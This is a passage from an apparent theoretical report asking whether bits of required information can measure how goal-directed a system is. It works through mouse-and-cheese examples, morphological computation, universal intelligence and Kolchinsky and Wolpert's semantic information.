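Required information avoids this problem because its utility function states which outcomes count. The comparison with blind policies carries over. A policy with zero mutual information is blind, so a system that does better than the best blind policy must be using some information, and I_req(u) is the least it can be using. The one-for-one exchange between bits of information and bits of result does not carry over. Under some measures of success, a single observed bit can yield many bits of optimization.

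### A necessary condition is not yet a grade

The theorem shows that a player needs information to narrow the output beyond the blind maximum, but having information doesn't guarantee any narrowing. In the string game, a player who sees all five digits could enter the opposite of each one. That player's choices would have 5 bits of mutual information with the computer's string, yet the output would keep all of its entropy, which is worse than the best blind player can do. *When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling* suggests that mutual information is probably necessary for having a model of the world, but not sufficient.

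Taking the minimum over policies, as required information does, removes this kind of waste, but it doesn't settle how much each bit improves performance. Cao and Feito (2012) write in *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* that physicists expect a system's performance to rise with the information its controller uses, but that a general proof is still missing. Their best-studied case is a ratchet that drives tiny particles in one direction by switching a force field on and off. At each step the controller learns at most 1 bit, which is the direction the particles would be pushed. The greatest possible gain over open-loop control is proportional to the square root of the information for particle flow, and to the information itself for power. If a noisy sensor cuts the information from 1 bit to half a bit, the maximum gain in power falls to 50% of its 1-bit value, while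 the maximum gain in flow falls only to 71%. So even within one system, equal increases in information need not bring equal increases in performance.

Cao and Feito also show how to add up information over time, which matters for a thermostat that takes many readings a day. When a controller acts repeatedly without letting the system settle in between, its measurements overlap. The entropy reduction then depends on the sum of

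I(S_k; A_k | A_1, …, A_{k−1})

over all steps k, that is, on what each action shares with the current state beyond what the earlier actions already revealed. A thermostat that checks a cold room every second takes thousands of readings an hour, and most of them tell it nothing new. Counting bits per reading would overstate its total.

Some systems also do well with few responses. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* gives the example of a bacterium that can only increase or decrease its rate of random movement, yet still finds food and avoids poisons in a complex environment. Having two actions limits each decision to 1 bit, the same as for the thermostat. According to the page, the bacterium succeeds because variety can also decrease spontaneously, as when a buffer absorbs shocks. A defender of the grade could reply that the bacterium makes many decisions and their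 bits accumulate. But then the ranking depends on adding the bits correctly, and the law of requisite variety alone gives no rank.

Even if a system must have information to be goal-directed, and some systems need more than others, the amount needed may not measure how goal-directed each one is. A longer journey takes more fuel, but the amount of fuel burnt does not measure how determined the driver is to arrive. Supporters of required information as a grade of goal-directedness would have to show that it rises whenever goal-directedness does, and that two systems with the same requirement do not differ in some other way that matters.

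### Ranking by the kind of processing

One such difference may be in how systems handle information. Kagan and colleagues sort systems into three classes by what they call information-processing order. In a Class I system, the output is the input multiplied by a gain, plus noise, so anyone who knows the gain can work back from the output to the input. A Class II system has an internal state that carries traces of past inputs, and it transforms its input irreversibly but by a fixed rule. In a Class III system, the rule changes after each output, depending on that output. They hold that only Class III systems can be agents.

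Kagan and colleagues illustrate the classes with simulations of three devices: a thermostatic switch, a memristor (an electrical component whose resistance depends on the voltages it has received before), and a memristor with an added mechanism that slowly adjusts its own sensitivity. They fed each device an oscillating signal and plotted output against input. The switch produced fixed points on two lines because it has no memory. The plain memristor traced the same loop repeatedly, which indicates memory under a fixed rule. The adaptive memristor's loop drifted over time. When they swept the signal from 0.1 to 10 cycles per second, the adaptive memristor's gain rose markedly, while the plain memristor's gain settled to a constant.

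Ranking systems by the bits they need can give a different order from ranking them by class. Suppose a mouse opens whichever of eight boxes smells of cheese, by a fixed reflex. It needs 3 bits, and since its choice reveals exactly where the cheese was, it resembles a Class I system. Another mouse has only two boxes, but the experimenter keeps changing which smell marks the cheese, and the mouse changes its rule accordingly. It needs 1 bit for each choice and belongs in Class III. Many people would call the second mouse the better example of an agent, because it keeps its goal when its old way of reaching it stops working, but it scores only a third as high as the first on required information per choice.

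The hierarchy does not grade goal-directedness either. Its classes can exclude a thermostat from agency, but they cannot rank two learning mice by how goal-directed they are. Kagan and colleagues test whether a rule is changing but do not try to measure adaptivity precisely. They do not claim that processing in the top class, Class III, is enough for agency, and their own adaptive memristor shows why, since it reaches that class without any learning. Their hierarchy concerns how information is transformed, whereas measures such as semantic information concern what information a system maintains, and they recommend using the two kinds of measure together.

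## Does the number describe the agent or its task?

Anyone who knows how the eight-box room works can draw its whole curve of required information without observing a mouse, because the calculation takes the minimum over every possible policy. The mouse being graded adds only its success rate, which picks out one point on the curve. The number therefore seems to describe the task rather than the mouse.

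Two mice that succeed equally often at the same task get the same grade, whatever goes on inside them. One mouse might picture what it would find in each box, compare the results and go to the best one. Another might have eight fixed reflexes, one for each place the smell can come from, which are in effect a lookup table. Both always find the cheese, so both score 3 bits. Anyone who thinks goal-directedness depends on what a system brings about can accept this. But if someone glued the lids down and left a gap at the back of each box, the first mouse might still get the cheese, while the second would keep pulling at the lid.

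### One mouse in three rooms

The same mouse, with the same policy, gets different grades in different rooms, which is harder to accept. A mouse that opens whichever of the eight boxes smells of cheese finds the cheese every day. In one room, each box is equally likely to hold the cheese. In another, the cheese is in box 3 on 90% of days and is equally likely to be in any of the other seven boxes on the remaining days. In the last room, it is always in box 3.

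To succeed every day, a mouse has to open the box that holds the cheese, so the required information equals the entropy of the cheese's position. For the room with the favourite box this is

0.9 × log₂(1/0.9) + 0.1 × log₂(7/0.1) = 0.14 + 0.61 = 0.75 bits

| Where the cheese is | Required for 100% success | Required for 90% success | Success rate of a mouse that always opens box 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
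| Equally often in each box | 3 bits | 2.25 bits | 12.5% |
| In box 3 on 90% of days | 0.75 bits | 0 bits | 90% |
| Always in box 3 | 0 bits | 0 bits | 100% |

The mouse is the same in every room, but its grade falls from 3 bits, the most this task allows, to the rock's grade. As the last column shows, a blind habit does better when the cheese is more predictable, so success requires fewer bits.

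A supporter of the grade could defend this result by pointing out, correctly, that success in the last room doesn't show how the mouse chooses, since someone could watch there for a year without learning whether it follows its nose or always opens box 3. But if the cheese were in box 5 tomorrow, a mouse that follows its nose would go to it and one that always opens box 3 would not, and most people would say that only the first had been after the cheese all along. Required information cannot reflect this difference, because a state that never occurs has probability zero and drops out of the sum. A measure that compares the mouse's choices with random ones would treat this case quite differently.

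### When the body does part of the work

A change of body can lower the number too. Hoffmann and Pfeifer (2012), in *The Implications of Embodiment for Behavior and Cognition*, use the term morphological computation for cases where the shape and materials of an animal or robot take over functions normally attributed to its brain. Their clearest example is a machine that walks down a slope without motors, sensors or a processor. Gravity supplies the energy, the legs swing like pendulums, and the machine's proportions keep it upright, though only on slopes of certain angles. Later versions walk on level ground with sensors that detect only floor contact and motors that receive one on/off signal per step.

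Another of their examples is a gripper made from a bag of ground coffee. The bag flows around an object when the robot presses the bag down, and then a pump draws out the air so the grains lock together. Suppose a robot has to pick up one of eight equally likely objects, and a rigid gripper needs a different grip for each. Perfect success with the rigid gripper requires 3 bits. With the coffee bag, the same commands work for every object, so the requirement is zero.

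The surroundings can help in the same way. On Archer and colleagues' small grid, reaching the corner takes fewer bits than reaching the centre because the wall stops the agent from overshooting. They add that this depends on bumps carrying little or no penalty. If every bump carried a penalty, places near the walls would become harder to reach.

Haeufle, Wochner and colleagues (2020), in *Muscles Reduce Neuronal Information Load*, measured the contribution of muscles. They simulated human arms and legs with either muscles or ideal motors in the joints, and made both kinds perform the same movement. They then made the control signals coarser, in both strength and timing, until the movement failed. They calculated the "control effort", in bits per second, from the coarsest signals that still worked.

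| Movement | Muscles, coarser commands | Muscles, coarser sensor signals | Motors, coarser commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointing at a target and holding still | 67.5 | 222.5 | 310.3 |
| Walking at about 1.3 metres per second | 1,490 | 1,290 | 3,280 |

If the number of bits measured goal-directedness, the walker with motors would be more than twice as goal-directed as the one with muscles, although both walk at about the same speed. A body that suits its task would always lower the grade. Haeufle and colleagues suggest that saving information may have helped to shape bodies during evolution, in which case natural selection would have made animals look less goal-directed.

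Haeufle and colleagues' figures are only a rough guide to required information. Their method keeps one controller and coarsens its signals, whereas required information is a minimum over all policies. It also counts the bits in a sequence of commands that never varies, which carries no information about the state. They call the muscles' advantage "a system property, not a controller property", but the second-best settings for the walker with motors took 6,460 bits per second, about twice as many as the best. Muscles also don't always reduce the information needed. In a thought experiment, an arm has to push with the same force at every joint angle. A motor can do this with one constant signal, which takes zero bits, while a muscle's force changes with its length, so its signal has to be adjusted continually.

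### Bits in the controller that do nothing

The body can make the brain's work easier without changing the amount of information required. Langer and Ay (2021), in *How Morphological Computation shapes Integrated Information in Embodied Agents*, contrast a sailor who steers by the stars with a bird that senses the Earth's magnetic field. If both hold the same course, their steering shares the same number of bits with their heading, but only the sailor has to work out the heading from several clues.

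To study such shifts, Langer and Ay simulated two-wheeled robots on a racetrack. Each wheel turns fast or slowly, so a robot has four movements and can never stop. It dies if its body touches a wall. Its two feelers detect only whether they are touching a wall. Their signals go directly to the wheels and to a controller whose two parts can influence each other and the wheels. The length of the feelers determines how much the body can help, and Langer and Ay tried ten lengths, from 0.5 to 2.75 units.

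For each length they recorded 20 million sensor and motor values from robots moving at random, which showed how each movement changes what the feelers detect. They then calculated policies that maximise the chance of being alive two moves later, rather than training the robots. They started the calculation from 100 random points because it can settle on different solutions. They described each solution with two quantities. Integrated information was how much each part of the controller contributed to the other's next state. It comes from a theory of consciousness, but they used it only to measure the controller's complexity. Morphological computation was how much the present feeler signal helps predict the next one when the movement is already known.

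As the feelers got longer, morphological computation rose and integrated information fell steadily. The robots were not equally successful at every length, since survival was best between 1.25 and 2.25 units, and the set-up is very simple. But the experiment also showed that a controller can process information without affecting how the robot moves. Integrated information was highest with the shortest feelers, where the controller had almost no influence on the wheels. When Langer and Ay disconnected the controller from the wheels, morphological computation still rose and integrated information still fell as the feelers got longer. A working controller improved survival only at middle lengths, where a lot of information was flowing into and out of it.

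### Comparing only within one environment

The simplest fix is to grade systems only against others in the same environment, so that no difference between grades can come from the task. In *Why Artificial Intelligence Needs a Task Theory*, Thórisson, Bieger and colleagues (2016) state that an AI agent's result depends on the task and environment as well as the agent, so nobody can reliably attribute the result to the agent unless the task and environment stay constant.

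In a fixed room, though, measuring bits adds very little to measuring the success rate. The required information never falls as the success rate goes up, and above the rate a blind mouse can reach, it always rises. Ranking mice by bits therefore gives the same order as ranking them by how often they find the cheese, except that every mouse at or below the blind rate scores zero. The planner and the mouse with the reflexes still get the same score. Otherwise, only the spacing between scores differs. With eight boxes, going from 50% to 60% success adds 0.31 bits, while going from 90% to 100% adds 0.75.

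This repair also gives up comparison between different kinds of systems, which was the main attraction of a scale in bits. A thermostat, for example, cannot be given the task of looking for cheese. Thórisson and colleagues reject a single test for all AI systems because it would have to suit every system and also distinguish between any two of them. They add that such a test would soon be out of date and would favour systems specialised for it.

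It is also unclear where the fixed environment ends. Thórisson and colleagues allow it to include the agent's body, so that only the controller is tested. On that view, the walker with muscles and the walker with motors are in different environments and can't be compared. If the body belongs to the agent instead, they can be compared, but the less suitable body gets the higher grade.

Thórisson and colleagues want a theory that relates tasks to one another by measurable features, much as aeronautical engineers know how a change in wind speed affects a flight. Results from different tasks could then be compared. Required information would be a good candidate for such a feature, but using it this way treats it as a measure of how demanding a task is, which is what the objection says it is.

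### Grading the information used

Another fix is to measure the information that the system's own policy uses instead of the minimum, so that the number depends on the mouse itself. On the turntable, two mice that bring the cheese to the hatch 80% of the time have the same minimum requirement of 1.72 bits, but the one whose misses are always by one place uses 2.28 bits.

The three rooms are still a problem. A mouse that always opens the correct box uses 3 bits, 0.75 bits or none, depending on the room, because its choices vary only as much as the cheese's location does. The planner and the mouse with reflexes follow the same policy, so they use the same number of bits. Looking for the difference inside the mouse is risky, because the controllers in Langer and Ay's robots held a lot of information that never reached the wheels.

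The new number also counts bits that serve no goal. Suppose a mouse opens the correct one of eight equally likely boxes and then taps the floor between one and sixteen times to match the brightness of a lamp. The tapping raises its total from 3 bits to 7, but the mouse doesn't want the cheese any more than before.

Salge and Polani observed a less artificial case in their treasure hunt, where ten agents could see which places the others visited and used this as a clue. While the treasure stayed in one place, the other agents followed once one had found it, and 99% of visits succeeded. When the treasure had a 1% chance of moving each turn, and the agents allowed for this, success fell to 10%, the same as chance, because they all kept going to the same place. Salge and Polani describe such mistaken herds as processing growing amounts of information that is not relevant to the task.

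Engineered systems also process more information than they need as a safety margin. Haeufle and colleagues estimate that a walking robot called MABEL processes about 64,000 bits per second, many times what their simulated walkers needed. They point out that nobody would run a robot at the minimum, where it is on the verge of falling over. It would be odd to give the robot a higher grade for this margin.

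### Averaging over many environments

The mouse whose cheese never moves differs from a mouse with a fixed habit only in what it would do elsewhere, so a grade could take other environments into account. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter did this for intelligence in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), where they define it as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formula, as it stands in *A Measure of Explanatory Effectiveness* (2023), is

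Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π,μ)

The sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate. V(π,μ) is the total reward agent π can expect in μ, which the definition keeps below 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates μ, so each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. Some such weighting is unavoidable because infinitely many environments cannot all count equally, as Legg and Hutter explain in *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007).

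Their formula averages rewards, so a supporter of the grade has to add the information requirement back, and the result depends heavily on how this is done. Take eight rooms, each with eight boxes, where the cheese is always in box 1 in the first room, always in box 2 in the second, and so on. Averaging the required information over the rooms gives zero, because a habit of opening the same box is enough in each room. If we instead pool the rooms and ask how many bits a single policy needs to succeed in all of them, the answer is 3. The mouse that follows its nose succeeds everywhere and scores 3, while the mouse that always opens box 3 succeeds in one room out of eight and scores zero.

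Pooling therefore distinguishes the two mice that looked the same when the cheese never moved. It can also distinguish a planner from a set of reflexes, if the family includes rooms that no reflex covers. But a pool of rooms is itself an environment, so the number depends on the rooms' weights, as it depended on the state probabilities before. Perfect success requires 3 bits if the weights are equal, 0.75 bits if one room has 90% of the weight, and none if that room has all of it.

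Legg and Hutter's weights do not settle the matter, because they depend on program length, which varies with the programming language. In a language where the program for room 3 is six bits shorter than the others, room 3 weighs 64 times as much as any other room. It then has 90% of the total weight, and the requirement falls to 0.74 bits. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that changing the reference machine can change which of two agents counts as more intelligent, although they found that natural choices of machine had little effect on the order of very simple agents.

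No program can compute K in general, and *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) describes the original formula as a theoretical definition unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly. One workaround is to test agents on a sample of environments. Another, mentioned in *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011), is to sum over a smaller class of environments, but then someone has to choose the class.

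Giving every environment equal weight would remove the need to choose weights. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) calculated the consequences in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*. Each of their environments has n states and m actions, and is defined by the probabilities with which each action leads from each state to every other. All such sets of probabilities are equally likely. The agent's policy assigns one fixed action to each state, so there are mⁿ possible policies.

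In almost every environment, exactly one of these policies is best. Each policy is best in an equal share of environments, because swapping the effects of two actions turns an environment that suits one policy into one that suits another. Learning which policy is best therefore rules out all but 1/mⁿ of the possible environments, which is n log₂ m bits of information. This holds for any reward that depends only on the state and is not the same in every state. With 25 states and four actions, the best policy carries 50 bits, whichever state the agent is trying to reach.

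This removes the dependence on a particular environment, but every perfect agent in a world of a given size then gets the same number. That number is also exactly the space needed to store a table with one of m actions for each of n states, so it cannot be used to rate a planner above a table, and Harwood and colleagues make no claim about how an agent implements its policy. Their bits measure what a whole policy reveals about the environment, not what each action reveals about the current state. Among the eight rooms where the cheese never moves, the best habit for a room carries 3 bits about which room it is, but a breeder could have bred that habit into the mouse, which would then not need to take in any information from day to day. The result covers only perfect agents without memory, and Harwood and colleagues leave open how many bits a nearly perfect one would carry.

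Averaging over a wide range of environments also means measuring general ability, as Legg and Hutter set out to do, instead of goal-directedness. An animal that persistently pursues one kind of prey in one kind of forest would do badly almost everywhere else. Its low average would show that it is a specialist, not that it lacks a goal.

### Dividing the required bits by the used bits

The last repair divides the required information by the information used. Kolchinsky and Wolpert's semantic efficiency is a measure of this kind. The ratio lies between 0 and 1 and equals 1 when a system uses no more bits than its success rate requires.

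| System | Success rate | Required | Used | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse that follows its nose, boxes equally likely | 100% | 3 bits | 3 bits | 1 |
| The same mouse, cheese in box 3 on 90% of days | 100% | 0.75 bits | 0.75 bits | 1 |
| The same mouse, cheese always in box 3 | 100% | 0 bits | 0 bits | undefined |
| Mouse that also taps out the lamp's brightness | 100% | 3 bits | 7 bits | 0.43 |
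| Mouse that lets the lamp decide | 12.5% | 0 bits | 3 bits | 0 |
| Mouse that smells only which half of the row to try | 25% | 0.08 bits | 1 bit | 0.08 |
| Mouse that is right one time in four, mistakes spread evenly | 25% | 0.08 bits | 0.08 bits | 1 |
| Thermostat in a room that is too cold half the time | 100% | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 |

The ratio handles waste well. Tapping lowers the grade, and choosing by the lamp reduces it to zero. The mouse that follows its nose gets the same grade in the first two rooms, which would not be true using either number alone. But in the room where the cheese never moves, the ratio is zero divided by zero, as it is for the rock.

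The ratio doesn't measure how much a system does. A thermostat that works perfectly gets the same grade as a mouse that finds the cheese among eight boxes, or among a million. Even a mouse that picks the wrong box three times in four can get full marks. A mouse that smells only which half of the row to try succeeds just as often but gets 0.08, because a single bit, used as well as possible, would have been enough for about 63% success. It seems wrong to call the mouse with 0.08 less than a tenth as goal-directed as the one with full marks, when it always goes to the correct half and the other does so only about 57% of the time.

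The ratio is also only as accurate as the estimate of the minimum, which is uncertain for tasks with many steps. When van Dijk and Polani looked ahead, their estimate of the minimum for the river crossing fell from 1.04 to 0.78 bits per jump. An agent that used 1.07 bits per jump would score 0.97 on the first estimate and 0.73 on the second, and a better search could lower the estimate again.

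## Which goal should the bits be counted against?

Every grade so far depends on the observer's assumption that the mouse is trying to get the cheese. The observer has to assume some goal because the calculation needs a utility function. If the observer attributes a different goal to the mouse, the number of bits can change even if the mouse behaves the same way.

Suppose a mouse opens the correct one of eight equally likely boxes every day. If its goal is to open that exact box, it needs 3 bits. If its goal is only to open a box in the correct half of the row, 1 bit is enough. A mouse with the second goal may still open the correct box every day, since that box is always in the correct half, and its choices would then look the same as those of a mouse with the first goal.

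The table gives the required information for three mice under four goals. The second mouse picks the right box on 80% of days and spreads its mistakes evenly over the other boxes. The third can smell only which half of the row the cheese is in, and picks at random within that half.

| Goal attributed | Mouse that is always right | Mouse that is right on 80% of days | Mouse that smells only the half |
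|---|---|---|---|
| The exact box | 3 bits | 1.72 bits | 0.08 bits |
| The correct pair of neighbouring boxes | 2 bits | 1.07 bits | 0.21 bits |
| The correct half | 1 bit | 0.49 bits | 1 bit |
| Any box | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |

The ranking of the mice also depends on the goal. If they want the exact box, the second mouse scores about twenty times as high as the third, but if they want the correct half, the third scores twice as high as the second.

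### How fine is the goal?

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard describe a goal as a state of the world that fits a list of propositions. Adding a proposition makes the goal more specific. A tennis player may want to win the match, or to win it in under a certain number of minutes. A mouse may want this piece of cheese or any piece, and may want to eat it now or only claim it for later. Rajcic and Søgaard think telling such goals apart takes precise definitions, which are impractical and may not carry over from toy examples to real cases.

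Experiments can answer some of these questions. If the lid of the correct box is wedged shut, a mouse that wants only the correct half should try the box next to it, while one that wants the cheese should keep pulling at the lid. But each experiment distinguishes only goals that would produce different behaviour in it, and someone can always add another proposition to the list.

Much of this uncertainty doesn't affect the grade. An extra proposition changes the required information only if it changes which actions count as success in some situation that occurs. In a room with one piece of cheese, wanting that piece and wanting any piece require the same number of bits. So do eating the cheese from hunger and eating it to keep it from a rival. The choice between the exact box and the correct half does affect the grade, because it changes how many boxes count as success.

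An observer can also judge a candidate goal by how much information it would leave unused. A mouse that wants only the correct half, and picks at random among its four boxes, would open the exact box one day in four, and would do so ten days in a row about once in a million attempts. An observer who sees ten exact choices can therefore discard the coarser goal, provided that mice do not take in information they have no use for. Van Dijk, Polani and Nehaniv (2010), in *What Do You Want to do Today?*, call a similar assumption the information parsimony hypothesis. Their evidence is that processing information takes energy. The retina uses 10% of a resting blowfly's energy, the human brain uses an estimated 20% of the body's, and fish that live in dark caves have evolved to lose the use of their eyes.

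But if we use this assumption to attribute goals, we will attribute too many. If a mouse never wastes information, then a mouse that uses a lamp to choose its box must want to follow the lamp, and a mouse that taps out the lamp's brightness must want to tap.

### A goal for every behaviour

An observer who can choose any utility function can find one that fits any behaviour. If a mouse always does the same thing in the same situation, the observer can assign 1 to whatever the mouse does and 0 to everything else. Under this utility function, the lamp mouse succeeds every day at opening the lamp's box, and its grade rises from 0 to 3 bits.

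The trick also works for systems that act partly at random. Write π(a|s) for the system's policy and p(a) for how often it takes each action overall, and set

U(s,a) = log₂ (π(a|s) / p(a))

For any utility function, the policy that reaches a given expected utility with the least information has the form p(a) exp(βU(s,a)) / Z(s). With this utility function and β = ln 2, that expression equals π(a|s), the system's own policy. The system therefore uses only the information it needs to perform as well as it does on the tailored goal.

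On the turntable, for example, one mouse stops the cheese at the hatch four times in five and one place short the rest of the time. It uses 2.28 bits, although getting the cheese that often requires only 1.72. The tailored utility function gives 2.68 points for the hatch, 0.68 for one place short, and minus infinity for anywhere else. The mouse averages 2.28 points, and no policy can reach that average with fewer than 2.28 bits. The calculation doesn't rule out that the mouse wants to miss one time in five, though few people would believe it.

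Taking the largest grade over all utility functions removes the observer's choice. Required information cannot exceed the information used, and the tailored function reaches that limit, so the largest grade always equals the information used. The rock still scores zero, because a system that uses no information cannot require any. But the lamp mouse gets 3 bits and the tapping mouse 7, and those scores were the reason for rejecting information used as a grade. Taking the smallest grade also fails, because a utility function that gives every outcome the same value requires no information, so every system would score zero.

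Restricting the class of goals avoids both extremes, but the result then depends on the restriction. Counting only goals about outcomes, and not goals about which actions the system takes, doesn't exclude the tailored goal on the turntable, which depends only on where the cheese stops. Counting only goals with short descriptions can still leave several to choose from, since "open the box with the cheese", "open a box in the half with the cheese" and "open the box the lamp points to" are all about equally short. Measures that predict behaviour from a goal require a similar choice when the goal is unknown.

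The goal could also come from the system's origin. A thermostat's goal is whatever its maker or user gave it, such as keeping a room at a set temperature. For organisms, the theory of teleosemantics gives natural selection the same role. A frog snaps its tongue at small black spots because, in its ancestors' surroundings, such spots tended to be flies, and frogs that ate flies did better. Kolchinsky and Wolpert don't adopt this theory because it applies only to things that undergo natural selection, which leaves out many synthetic systems. They also object that it makes the meaning of a system's information depend on the system's past, whereas they want a definition based on how the system now behaves in its environment.

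### Bits about which goal to pursue

So far the mouse has had one goal, and only the position of the cheese has varied. Suppose instead that eight boxes always hold the same eight foods in the same order, and each day the mouse wants one of the foods at random. It now needs no information about the boxes, but it needs 3 bits about which food it wants.

Van Dijk and colleagues call this second quantity relevant goal information. They treat the current goal as a variable G and let the policy depend on it as well as on the state. Relevant goal information is the smallest value of

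I(G;A|S)

with which a policy reaches a given level of utility. It measures how much knowing the goal reduces uncertainty about the action, for someone who already knows the state. They add that they do not mean to imply that the agent contains an explicit representation of its goal.

The two kinds of information can hide each other. Suppose the eight foods sit on a ring that stops in a random position each day, and the mouse's wishes also vary at random. An onlooker then can't learn anything about the ring's position from the box the mouse opens. The mutual information between state and action is zero, although the mouse always gets what it wants. Only an onlooker who knows the day's wish can recover the full 3 bits. An observer who assumed the mouse always wanted cheddar would see it succeed one day in eight and grade it zero.

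Van Dijk and colleagues tested relevant goal information on a simulated agent in a grid of six rooms joined by doorways. Every cell in the rooms was equally likely to be the goal. The agent moved north, east, south or west, and its reward for reaching the goal counted for less the longer it took. With half the goal information that the best policy needs, the agent reached nearly 90% of the best performance.

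The amount of information the agent needed also varied by location. It was high in the middle of the grid, where the goal could lie in any direction, and lower in remote cells and along walls, where most goals lay the same way. The agent often needed little information in a doorway, where only two moves are useful. It needed the most a few cells before the doorways, where the routes to different rooms cross. An agent that uses as little information as possible makes the same move for as many goals as it can, so it doesn't commit to a route until it reaches such a crossing.

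Van Dijk and colleagues then calculated how much of the information needed in each cell was new, meaning that the agent had not needed it in earlier moves. The agent needed most of the new information at doorways and corners. Similarly, a bee first needs to know which patch to fly to, and only on arrival which of the resources there to visit. They propose that an agent has reached a sub-goal when new information about the goal starts to guide its actions. This defines sub-goals without deciding beforehand which places are important.

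To an outside observer, relevant goal information is how much an agent's actions reveal about its goal, so an agent that minimises it behaves as though it were hiding its intentions. *Learning to Share and Hide Intentions using Information Regularization* (2018) treats this information as an upper bound on how well an observer can infer the goal from the actions. If it is zero, nobody can guess the goal from the actions better than by chance. A related quantity in *Action-Sufficient Goal Representations* (2026) measures how much more the full goal reveals about the action once the state and a simplified version of the goal are known. If the full goal adds nothing, the simplified version works just as well for choosing actions.

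Relevant goal information fails as a grade of goal-directedness because it is zero for any agent with a single fixed goal, however hard or skilfully the agent pursues it. With only one goal, there is no uncertainty about G to remove. A mouse that only ever wants cheese scores the same as a rock, while a mouse whose goal varies among eight scores up to 3 bits. The number measures how many different goals the agent can serve and how differently it must act for each.

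### Letting survival fix the goal

The most developed reply to the attribution problem comes from Kolchinsky and Wolpert, who let the system's own survival supply the goal. For this they need a number for how far a system still exists at a later time τ, which they call its viability. They use the negative entropy of the system's state at that time:

V = Σ p(x_τ) log₂ p(x_τ)

Their argument is that a body's matter can be arranged in far fewer ways if the body is alive than if it is dead. By one estimate they cite, the possible arrangements of the atoms in an *E. coli* bacterium outnumber the living ones by a factor of about 2 to the power of 46 million. If the entropy over arrangements is high, the probability cannot be concentrated in the small set of living ones. Suppose a body has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible arrangements, of which 2¹⁰⁰ are alive, and the entropy is 550 bits. Their bound then puts the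 probability of being alive at no more than about (1000 − 550) / (1000 − 100), or 50%.

The next step is to find which information keeps viability up. In the procedure below, x₀ and y₀ are the starting states of the system and its environment.

1. Choose a coarse-graining φ, which lumps some states of the environment together.
2. Scramble the start, so that the system's state depends only on the lump and not on the exact state within it: p(x₀|y₀) becomes p(x₀|φ(y₀)).
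3. Let system and environment run on by their usual dynamics until time τ, and work out the viability.
4. Repeat this for every possible φ, and note the highest viability reached for each number of bits that survives the scrambling.

The results form the information/viability curve, which resembles the curve of bits against utility for required information. Semantic information is the smallest number of bits on the curve that keeps viability as high as it was without scrambling. Suppose a system knows which of two places has its food, and also has 1,000 bits of information that make no difference to its survival. It has 1,001 bits in all, but only 1 bit of semantic information. Semantic efficiency is the ratio of semantic information to total information, here about 0.001.

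Kolchinsky and Wolpert also define the value of the information as the viability lost when all of it is scrambled. In their thought experiments with swapped surroundings, this value is high for the food-caching birds and very low for the rocks. It is low for the hurricanes too, although a hurricane, unlike a rock, persists only while energy flows through it from the warm ocean to the cold air. This ordering matches most people's intuitions.

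### The food-seeking model

Kolchinsky and Wolpert calculated these quantities for a simulated agent on a line of five locations. The food is equally likely to be at any of them, and the agent starts at location 3 knowing exactly where the food is. At each step it moves towards the food, and it eats once it is within one location of the food. If it has not eaten within five steps, it dies, and they represent death as a state with an entropy of 100 bits. They measured viability after five steps.

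The agent starts with log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits, of information about the food. If the food is at location 2, 3 or 4, the agent can eat at once, so the differences between these locations do not matter. The best scrambling groups them together and keeps locations 1 and 5 separate. The agent's semantic information is the entropy of the three groups, which have probabilities 1/5, 3/5 and 1/5, or 1.37 bits.

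At least in this small world, the model determines whether to count the bits against the exact box or the correct half. Nobody has to decide how finely the agent's goal distinguishes between places, because the differences that count are those that affect its survival.

Kolchinsky and Wolpert then reversed the agent's behaviour, so that it moved away from the food. The last row of the table adds the required information, as defined in this report, for an agent whose goal is to eat in time.

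| | Food-seeker | Food-avoider |
|---|---|---|
| Information about the food at the start | 2.32 bits | 2.32 bits |
| Semantic information | 1.37 bits | 1.37 bits |
| Semantic efficiency | about 0.6 | about 0.6 |
| Value of the information | 22.1 bits | −13.7 bits |
| Required information for its rate of eating | 0.4 bits | 0 bits |

The required information is lower because it is a minimum over all policies. A policy that always eats must go left when the food is at location 1 and right when it is at location 5, but it can toss a coin when the food is at any of the other three. It therefore needs 1 bit in two cases out of five, or 0.4 bits on average. The food-avoider eats only when the food starts within reach, which is 60% of the time. An agent that always went left would eat 80% of the time without any information, so eating 60% of the time requires none.

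Semantic information, by contrast, is the same for both agents, because it counts the bits that affect viability, whether they raise or lower it. The value of the information does differ between them. Kolchinsky and Wolpert consider negative values useful because they give a sense in which a system can misrepresent the world.

Value also has problems as a grade. Scrambling all the food-seeker's information makes it miss the food in 6 cases out of 25. Multiplied by the 100 bits assigned to death, that gives 24 bits, so nearly all of the 22.1 bits comes from the number chosen for how disordered death is. Value also depends on the size of the reward. Kolchinsky and Wolpert describe a system that must choose between two places, one of which holds a hamburger with a million joules of energy. One bit about its location saves half a million joules on average, which at room temperature is more than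 10²⁶ times the least energy needed to acquire the bit. A hamburger twice the size would double the value of the same bit without making the system more goal-directed.

### Stored and observed bits

The food-seeker has its information from the start, and Kolchinsky and Wolpert call the part that matters stored semantic information. A bacterium that swims towards food instead keeps measuring the chemicals around it. For this case they define observed semantic information, which uses transfer entropy in place of the initial mutual information:

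I(Y_t; X_{t+1} | X_t)

The measure is the information that the environment's present state Y_t provides about the system's next state, beyond what the system's present state already provides. It is summed over all the steps, and the flow from environment to system is scrambled at each step while the starting point is left unchanged.

The two measures can give completely different results. Suppose food is in one of two places, and one mouse remembers which while another has to look. If both eat every time and would starve otherwise, the first has 1 bit of stored semantic information and no observed bits about the food's location, while the second has 1 observed bit and no stored ones.

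The bits that keep a system alive can also be outside it. Kolchinsky and Wolpert mention the artificial pancreas, a device that measures a person's blood sugar and delivers insulin. The person's survival depends on information that flows from the person to the device, so counting it would require another measure, which they leave for later work.

They conclude by defining a physical system as an autonomous agent "to the extent that it has a large measure of semantic information". They also suggest that a high level of semantic information is necessary, though perhaps not sufficient, for a system to be alive.

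### Low entropy is not the same as existing

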